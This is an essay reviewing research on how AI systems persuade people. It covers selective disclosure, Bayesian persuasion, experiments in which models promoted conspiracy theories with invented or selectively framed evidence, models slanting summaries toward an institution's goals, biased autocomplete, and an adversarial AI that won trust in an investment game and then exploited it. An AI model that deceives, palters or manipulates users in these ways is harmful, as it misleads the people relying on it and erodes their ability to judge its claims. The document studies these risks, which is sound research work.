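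The council can at least find out how many jobs the contractor has done. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a foreign war has little idea how many relevant facts it left out, and a model trained on much of the internet can choose from far more facts than the reader could list. If the reader assumes there were ten facts to choose from when there were 30, they will be far too confident in the answer, but if they assume the worst about every source, they will learn nothing even from honest ones.

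### When suspicion forces the truth out

Two economics papers from 1981 argue that, under the right conditions, a seller gains nothing by choosing which truths to tell suspicious buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so to get the best price. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will also speak up, and so on down to one apple. Buyers therefore conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box and that one who promises "at least six" has exactly six.

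In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The seller doesn't lie, and buyers can check claims at no cost.
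- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers can tell when the seller is holding something back.
- Disclosing and understanding the information costs nothing.
- Buyers draw the worst conclusion that the disclosure allows.

A truth constraint (an instruction or training that limits a model to accurate claims) would meet only part of the first condition, and the others are harder to meet. A chatbot that doesn't mention a side effect may not know about it, so the reader can't treat the silence as an admission. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot does let readers ask questions, such as how many jobs were late. A truthful assistant then has to answer or visibly avoid the question. But the reader has to think of the question, which is hardest on unfamiliar subjects.

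Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that will fit. The contractor's list, with room for ten facts out of 100, is an example. Milgrom's buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one she hears. But she still decides with much less information than the salesman has.

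The problem gets worse if she doesn't know how many facts there are. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies senders with large datasets who can drop observations but not fake them. Their best strategy is to imitate the data that a better state of the world would have produced. Ten punctual jobs out of ten look suspicious, since even a reliable contractor is late 40% of the time. A cleverer assistant would report all 40 punctual jobs and 27 of the late ones. That matches the complete record of a reliable contractor who has done 67 jobs, and a council that believed the record was complete would be more than 99% confident that the contractor was reliable.

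In Gao's model, readers know that senders can mislead them with true statements, so they are sceptical of every sender. This scepticism hurts honest senders who have little data and good news, and it benefits senders who have a lot of data and bad news. An AI system arguing a weak case would usually resemble the second group. The example also shows that admitting a few drawbacks is poor evidence that a message is balanced.

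### A prosecutor who hides nothing

Even if a rule forced the assistant to report everything it found, it could still choose what to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how much this choice can matter, even when the other person is perfectly rational and knows what the persuader is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the full result honestly. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. She would convict only the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect.

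The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After an incriminating result, the defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The model assumes that she convicts when she is indifferent, so she convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. This assumption hardly matters, because if the investigation cleared one more innocent person, she would prefer to convict the other 59.

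The judge never believes anything false about the odds. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she correctly concludes that an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt. But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She gets 70 cases out of 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief beforehand. Her belief in guilt is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages to the original 30%. The prosecutor therefore can't raise her average belief in guilt. He gains because she must either convict or acquit. He gets as many cases as possible just over the threshold for conviction and loses nothing on the others, where she would have acquitted anyway.

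The result depends on the prosecutor committing to an investigation that the judge can observe, and on the judge getting no information from anyone else, such as a defence lawyer with a separate laboratory. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) relaxes the commitment by letting the sender run extra tests in private and report only the helpful ones. This can hurt the sender, because a reader who doesn't know how many extra tests the sender could run may distrust the results. The prosecutor can still get his 60%, however, because a judge who is already convicting doesn't need more evidence, and no true evidence could convict the people whom the investigation has cleared.

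An AI agent that evaluates products could do something similar. Suppose a hospital asks one to test patient-record software, and the agent chooses tests that every good product passes and that three in seven bad ones pass too. Every test result in its report could be accurate and complete. Someone would have to examine the choice of tests to find the problem, and a hospital that delegates testing may lack the expertise. Unlike the judge, the hospital might not realise how weak the tests were, so it could be both badly informed and overconfident.

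### Conspiracy theories, with and without lies

These models describe ideal reasoners. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested real people in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. They then had a written conversation with a model the researchers had told to argue either for the theory ("bunking") or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

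In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other, standard GPT-4o had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of checkable pro-theory claims that a fact-checking model rated as false.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
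|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.55 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the truth constraint, both versions of GPT-4o raised belief about as much as they lowered it. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting the theories, and Gemini was better at debunking them. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, since it still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, because it behaved so differently.

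A reader who correctly understood how the AI chose its claims could still be misled in a particular case, but on average the AI's evidence should reduce their belief in something false. These people came to believe false theories more, so they can't have discounted enough for the AI selecting and inventing claims. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, more informative and less adversarial than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after being misled than after the opposing arguments. Costello and colleagues suggest that the bunking AI seemed less adversarial because it agreed with something people already found partly plausible.

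People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Age and political views made no reliable difference.

### What the truth constraint removed

When GPT-4o had to be truthful, its promotion of conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.55 points instead of 11.9. Its debunking was about as effective as before.

Part of the reduction came from the model not following its instructions, as it tried to promote the theory in only 85.2% of the conversations. In many of the others, it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did comply, its effect was between 7 and 8 points, or 64% of the standard model's. On a rough calculation, non-compliance explains about two fifths of the overall reduction and weaker persuasion the rest.

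The 64% is the most relevant figure for a persuader limited to the truth, but it is inexact because the model still made some false claims. It made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation, and 5.9% of them were false, which averages a little under one per conversation. Those falsehoods probably don't explain the remaining effect, because belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the truth-constrained conversations.

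Costello and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to the constrained or unconstrained model. They ran the two versions as separate experiments and did not preregister the truth-constrained one. Participants averaged 48 years old in one experiment and 59 in the other. Debunking worked about equally well in both groups, though, which would be unlikely if one group were simply harder to persuade.

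The researchers describe what remained as paltering. A model that is not allowed to invent evidence can still emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply something false. The researchers think the local truth of each claim may be only weakly related to the global truth of the conclusion.

Conspiracy theories are especially hard to argue for truthfully because most of the evidence is against them. A policy question such as the state pension age has plenty of good evidence on both sides, so a truth constraint would probably weaken a persuader less there than it weakened GPT-4o, which lost about a third of its persuasive effect.

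### Corrections and refusals

After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A separate copy of GPT-4o, given the transcript and the first model's instructions, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the bunking conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level. One participant's rating of the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the bunking conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

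This shows that a single persuasive conversation needn't do permanent damage. But the correction came immediately, from a system that had access to exactly what the first one had said, and people had just learned that the first one might have deceived them. Users outside an experiment would rarely have any of these advantages. The method also works by rebutting false claims. If an argument misleads only by omission, the corrector has to supply the missing context, which is harder than pointing out a false claim.

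GPT-5.2 received the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, but only 3.6% of its claims were false. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore build a capable model that largely resists such requests, although Claude, Gemini and Grok complied with 88% to 97% of them.

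However, a system can more easily refuse to promote a conspiracy theory than refuse to mislead people with true statements for a legitimate employer. A request to argue that the moon landings were fake is itself a warning, while a request to summarise a mortgage for a customer seems routine, even if the bank hopes the customer will take the loan.

### The same facts in a different order

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested ordinary requests of this kind. In each of its 160 scenarios, someone had to make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and the model received three facts in favour and three against. One instruction asked for a concise summary to support the decision. The other gave the model a role in an institution and stated the institution's goal, such as more sign-ups. Neither instruction told the model to hide anything.

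The 12 model versions tested all responded to the institution's goal by moving favourable facts earlier and wording the facts more favourably. They hardly ever responded by leaving out unfavourable facts. Compared with the neutral summaries, the chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. As for wording, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900", which is equally accurate.

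JANUS measures the summaries and not their effect on readers, so the distortions may have changed few decisions. The finding about omissions is encouraging, but the task made omissions less likely because a model can easily include every fact when there are only six. A chatbot answering an open question has to leave out most of what it could say, and JANUS doesn't measure how an institution's goal affects what the chatbot leaves out.

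### A true story with 50 million viewers

Accurate but misleading stories were a problem before chatbots became popular. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared such stories with outright falsehoods during the US rollout of COVID-19 vaccines. They measured how posts affected people's willingness to be vaccinated in experiments with 18,725 participants, then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook.

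Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged posts that encouraged scepticism about vaccines, but few people saw them. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, the researchers estimated that the unflagged posts had 46 times the total impact. One unflagged *Chicago Tribune* story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that more than 50 million people saw the story, over six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined.

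The story was true, and the newspaper presumably wasn't trying to put anyone off vaccines. But readers can learn little about a vaccine's risk from a single death unless they also know how many people had the vaccine and how many of them would have died in those two weeks anyway, and the headline gave neither number.

The estimate of 46 combines an effect per view with the number of views. Nobody directly observed how many people refused a vaccine because of a post, and the estimate doesn't measure how persuasive AI is. The true stories were less persuasive but did more harm in total, partly because fact-checkers had no grounds to flag them. A truth constraint on AI could have the same weakness. It would reduce the effect of each message, but the remaining messages would pass any check of their individual claims.

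### Does the truth keep an advantage?

An optimist could reply that true conclusions have more and better evidence, so honest persuaders should win in the long run, especially if dishonest ones can't lie. Some of the evidence supports this. In the quiz experiment with Claude, people followed its advice almost twice as often when it argued for the right answer as when it argued for the wrong one.

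In the first conspiracy experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while bunking moved 7% that far. The average effects were similar, so bunking mostly produced smaller changes, perhaps by persuading people that the theory might have some truth to it. But a slight increase in doubt can be enough for someone who wants to delay a vaccination campaign or a safety measure, even if nobody is convinced of an alternative.

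People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Bunking by Claude or Grok raised the share willing to post in favour by about 9 points each, but neither rise was statistically significant. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs from AI would spread less readily than corrections. But people can make many important decisions, such as how to vote or which medicine to take, without saying anything in public.

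Other evidence suggests that truth helps an AI persuade mainly when readers already know something about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had them talk with an AI that argued for a right or wrong answer. In a preliminary test, students had got only 47% of these two-choice questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Arguing for the right answer gave the AI an advantage only when people had been very confident of their own answer. That may explain why the truth did so much better in the quiz, where people working alone got 70% right.

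Experience helped people judge the AIs only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, an AI that had always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without it, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, a difference Jones and colleagues did not find significant. People evidently couldn't tell from the arguments alone which AI to trust. The consistently wrong AI argued for plainly wrong answers, which should be easier to detect than a slanted selection of true facts.

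People can judge a recipe the same evening they try it, but the results of a pension plan can take 30 years to appear, and a minister who rejects a policy may never find out how it would have worked. Decisions like these also often have no single true answer, because the choice depends on how people weigh benefits against drawbacks. A persuader can then build an accurate case for either side, and a rule against false statements gives it no reason to mention the other.

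## How much influence fits through a narrower channel?

A persuader who can choose from thousands of true facts benefits from having room to present them. A stricter text-only restriction would limit the text itself, requiring the AI to write less, write more slowly, or return only a list, a suggested phrase, or a yes or no. Researchers have tested several such channels, though usually for other reasons.

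### Human length and human speed

In the contests with debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's lead came from this difference in throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces written content, by running a version of the AI at the debaters' pace. Software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, and the prompt set a target of about 51 words.

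The models kept to the target only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it every day. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, the prompt would then ask for 42 to bring the final average back to 51. The replies averaged 55 words overall.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Wait for a reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
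| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | n/a |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | −4.1 pp |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive (a difference of 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI kept about 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect with less than a fifth of the text, roughly 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900. It still made a third as many claims because it made almost twice as many per hundred words, so the word limit apparently cut padding more heavily than evidence.

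The debaters' figure of about five claims follows from their reported gain of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching. They made fewer than half as many claims as the restricted AI but persuaded people just as well, so they must have had another advantage, perhaps a better choice of arguments or a more human manner.

The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. Shorter replies have room for fewer claims, but the wait may also have helped people resist. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages leave readers less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of objections. Despite the delay, people stayed for an average of 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI. But they were paid, and someone using an ordinary chatbot might well give up if they had to wait a minute and a half for three sentences.

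The limits made people feel less understood as well as less informed, although nobody had told the model to be colder. Limiting text may therefore have some of the same effect as banning warmth.

However, limiting each reply doesn't stop an AI from holding thousands of conversations at once, while a champion debater can hold only one.

### A single message

Another way to narrow the channel is to limit the AI to a single message. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some people a 200-word persuasive message instead of a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points with GPT-4o, a 41% increase, and by 3.60 points with GPT-4.5, a 52% increase.

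These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points with either model, about a third less than the conversation did. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas most adults can read 200 words in about a minute, so the single message was far more persuasive per minute.

### Only the order of a list

A search engine can influence people without writing anything, through the order in which it lists pages. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

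In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the test with the 2015 British election, as part of three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants read neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, said whom they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, but one group saw the pages most favourable to Cameron first, and another saw those most favourable to Miliband first. After the search, 39.0% more people chose the favoured candidate than before, close to the 37.1% in the original experiment.

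This percentage is the increase in the number of supporters, not a shift in percentage points. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, give the underlying counts for a similar experiment on whether AI is useful or dangerous. Of 246 people who saw biased rankings, 124 chose the favoured view beforehand and 155 afterwards. The number of supporters therefore rose by 25.0%, but their share of the group rose by only about 13 points, from 50% to 63%. The number of supporters rose by 30.9% in the experiment on fracking and by 17.8% in the one on whether people are born gay. The researchers had screened out anyone with strong beliefs on the topic, so the results provide little evidence about people who have already made up their minds.

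Real elections may leave less room for influence. One of the original experiments involved more than 2,000 undecided Indian voters and the three leading candidates for prime minister. NDTV reported that the rankings moved around 12% of votes towards the candidate they favoured. Bonart and Schaer (2018), in *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results*, mention criticism that the 2015 paper exaggerated its effect sizes. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) also notes doubts about the strength of the effect.

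The order of a list probably has little power by itself. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), participants searched lists of up to ten results, arranged in either the most or the least biased order. The degree of bias helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to an article. Ranking seems to work by affecting which of other people's arguments a reader sees. A system that returned only links would therefore have a narrow channel, but it could still influence people through anything on the web.

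A warning banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured cut the increase from 39.0% to 22.1%, and labels on each result cut it to 13.8%. Without a warning, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

### Finishing someone else's sentences

Some writing assistants suggest the next few words without addressing an argument to anyone. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favor either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad.

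Afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Yet people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% of people recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

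The researchers didn't record participants' opinions before the writing task, to avoid committing them to a position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues that did. In the second of its two experiments, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote alone did not.

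The first experiment, with 1,485 people, was about standardised tests in schools. Suggestions of about 24 words shifted attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which would be about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. That is close to the effect of a whole conversation with an AI in the expert contests, though the questions and comparison groups were different. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions.

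A third group in that experiment read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views changed less. This suggests the information in the arguments isn't the only cause of the change. People may infer what they believe from what they write, or the suggestions may keep one side of the question in mind while they think. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations.

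Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but the shift was no smaller in either group. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people with an assistant found its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A rule requiring text-only, emotion-free output would also allow this assistant, since it produces a few plain words at a time and the user can reject all of them.

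### Steering choices without language

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes experiments in which an AI "adversary" tried to influence people's choices without using words. In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. After each choice, a smiley face meant they had earned a cent and a sad face meant they had not. The adversary decided in advance which choices would pay in each round, aiming to make people prefer one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was the better choice overall.

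The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. The adversary then trained against this network, which let it play far more games than human volunteers could have. When it played against 157 new people, they chose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

Simulated games show how it did this. The adversary rewarded the target square early on, until the player had settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player rarely saw them. Each face correctly showed whether the choice had earned a reward, so the adversary influenced the player by controlling which true information the player saw, much as a person can persuade by presenting only some of the true arguments.

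In the second experiment, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and received no information about how each person was doing. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes appeared at random.

The third experiment was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person could hand over some of their money, the experimenters tripled it, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The researchers trained another version to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the same method can also serve people's interests.

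These were simple games for pennies, and the adversary controlled the payoffs, which a chatbot usually does not. It also needed data from hundreds of earlier players and many rounds with each new one. A system that replies once to a stranger has none of these advantages, but a product that millions of people use every day might come closer to having them.

### One bit can settle a large question

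Engineers measure the capacity of a channel in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the reader expects a "yes" with probability *p*, the answer carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This comes to 1 when *p* is 50% and to about 0.47 when *p* is 90%, so a yes or no can never carry more than one bit. The order of 30 search results can carry at most about 108 bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store 14 letters.

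Bits measure how many alternatives a message can distinguish, not how much those alternatives matter. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whether a hospital board is asking if it should close the dialysis unit or someone is asking if they should paint their shed green.

A narrow channel limits how many outcomes the system can choose from. With one bit, it can only choose between two actions that somebody else has defined. Each extra bit doubles the number of options. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, and 33 are enough to single out any person alive. How much protection a narrow channel offers therefore depends on the total number of answers the system gives, and also on how bad the worst available outcome would be.

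A bare answer contains no argument, so its influence depends on whether people trust the source. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives an idea of how much a one-bit answer can influence people. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.72% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of trials where it agreed. The AI was biased, and using it made people's own judgements more biased. But participants had little at stake, and they kept their own answer in about two thirds of the disagreements.

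### What useful advice can cost

Advice helps only if it can change what someone does, which is the problem with narrowing the channel further. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* describes a game that makes this trade-off between help and influence easy to calculate. A player bets on blue or green, and a pie chart shows the true odds. An adviser, who gets a private tip that is right 80% of the time, can communicate only by holding up a blue or green card.

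Suppose an honest adviser always shows the colour in the tip and a hostile one always shows the other colour. The table gives the player's chance of winning and how sure the player should be that the adviser is honest before following a card that contradicts the chart. These figures are calculated from the rules, not taken from the experiment's results.

| Odds on the chart | Without advice | Following an honest adviser | Following a hostile adviser | Confidence in honesty needed |
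|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 80% | 20% | 58% |
| 65 to 35 | 65% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| 75 to 25 | 75% | 80% | 20% | 92% |

With odds of 75 to 25, good advice adds 5 points to the player's chance of winning and hostile advice takes away 55. A player who is less than 92% sure the advice is good should ignore the card whenever it contradicts the chart. The adviser then can't harm or help the player. A player who trusts the adviser enough to follow the card can gain the 5 points but risks losing the 55.

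Any system whose output is useful enough to change a decision can also change it for the worse. This problem was central to early thought experiments about "oracles", hypothetical AI systems that would do nothing but answer questions in text.

The trade-off gets harder as AI becomes more capable. If an AI is usually right about things people can't work out for themselves, they have good reason to follow it and little chance of noticing when it is wrong. A good record on small questions doesn't guarantee a good answer on a large one. In the investment game, for example, the adversary's early generosity made its later behaviour profitable.

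### When the answer can be checked

The strongest argument for narrow channels is that some answers can be checked without trusting their source. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given the answer "83 and 97" can confirm it in under a minute, whether the source is honest, persuasive or hostile. If the player in the card game could test each card before betting and discard the false ones, the worst result would rise from 20% to the player's chance without advice.

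A hospital could use an AI in this way to draw up its nurses' rota. The hospital writes down its rules on hours, rest and qualifications, and an ordinary program rejects any rota that breaks them. The AI returns only the rota, with no explanation or recommendation. It can still choose among the rotas that pass. If about a thousand pass, it has about ten bits of choice, which it could use to give certain nurses all the night shifts. The hospital can reduce this freedom by adding a rule that night shifts must be shared equally.

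The search experiments fit this approach. Warnings only weakened the effect of a biased ranking, but Epstein and colleagues eliminated it by alternating between pages that favoured each candidate. Because a fixed rule set the order, the search engine could not favour either side. Even the limits on length and speed may make checking easier, since a reader given two claims and a minute and a half to consider them can look them up more easily than one given six at once.

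Narrow, checkable answers therefore reduce the risk, and for tasks such as rotas they could remove most of it. But many important questions have no such check. Nobody can confirm beforehand that closing the dialysis unit is right, and people may still disagree afterwards. For a question like this, a one-word answer may be worse than a long one. A page of reasons gives the AI more room to persuade the board, but it also lets the board look for flaws in the reasoning, which it can't do if the AI says only "yes".

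## Do laboratory effects reach the wider world, and will more capable systems persuade better?

In most experiments so far, researchers paid volunteers to take part and recorded their views within minutes of the conversation. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get people to listen, and the change of mind may need to last until an election or a board meeting.

### What was left after ten months

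In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote again to everyone who had taken part in their contests between AI and expert persuaders. Of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

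The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. The 1.9 points are still informative, because participants who had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to continue doing so for months.

Effects also faded in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. After five weeks, 57% of its effect remained. About as much remained (56%) for a video in which a teacher told a personal story about such students. This comparison didn't test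 the role of emotion, because the chatbot was also instructed to show compassion and build rapport.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford suggests that the effects fade because whatever first led someone to a belief is still there after the chat, and because during an election campaign somebody else will soon argue the opposite.

Fading matters less when the persuader needs only a single act, such as signing a document or revealing a password. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received another £1 bonus, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave, but Save the Children kept the original donations.

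### Getting anyone to listen

Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Chen and colleagues built their study around the same distinction, which they took from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Laboratory experiments leave out the first step, so the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms for conversations with a chatbot, and compared the cost with that of unskippable YouTube video ads.

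| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, unpaid conversation | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube video ad | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video ad only because of how Chen and colleagues adjusted the laboratory results. People in an experiment have to watch the whole video, so they asked 12 experts how much of the laboratory effect an ad would have in the real world. The experts' median answer was 14% and their lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, partly because real campaigns usually have tiny effects, but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, and even the cheapest chatbot conversation would cost nearly seven times as much per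 persuaded voter.

Getting people to talk to the chatbot was a bigger obstacle than paying for the conversations. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that the chatbot would win about 57,000 votes if half of all American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate. That could decide a very close state, but it would not change public opinion much.

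Ben Tappin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, argued more generally in a 2025 paper that pieces of digital content differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are to each viewer. A message that is twice as persuasive as its rival therefore has less total effect if the rival has ten times the audience. The true but misleading vaccine stories on Facebook, for example, did most of their harm because they had so many views. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms may tighten their identity checks as AI improves, which would leave a persuasive system with fewer people to talk to.

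### Campaign chatbots and a Reddit forum

Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion in the wider world and concluded that there was none to be found. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost badly. Successful AI persuasion should have produced a late swing towards them, but polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads.

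Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easier by giving the AI advantages that a doorstep canvasser lacks. The subjects have signed up to read long messages, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

The evidence about reach is convincing, but the evidence about persuasion is much weaker. Ads can't answer questions, so we can learn little about conversation from them, and a party can lose an election for many reasons. The texting campaign did use conversation, but even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 13 points seen in the expert contests, the average among all the voters it texted would have risen by only 0.2 points, which no poll could detect. The election results are what one would expect if AI persuades the people who talk to it but hardly anyone talks to it. The influence operations date from 2024 or earlier,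 when models were much less capable than today's.

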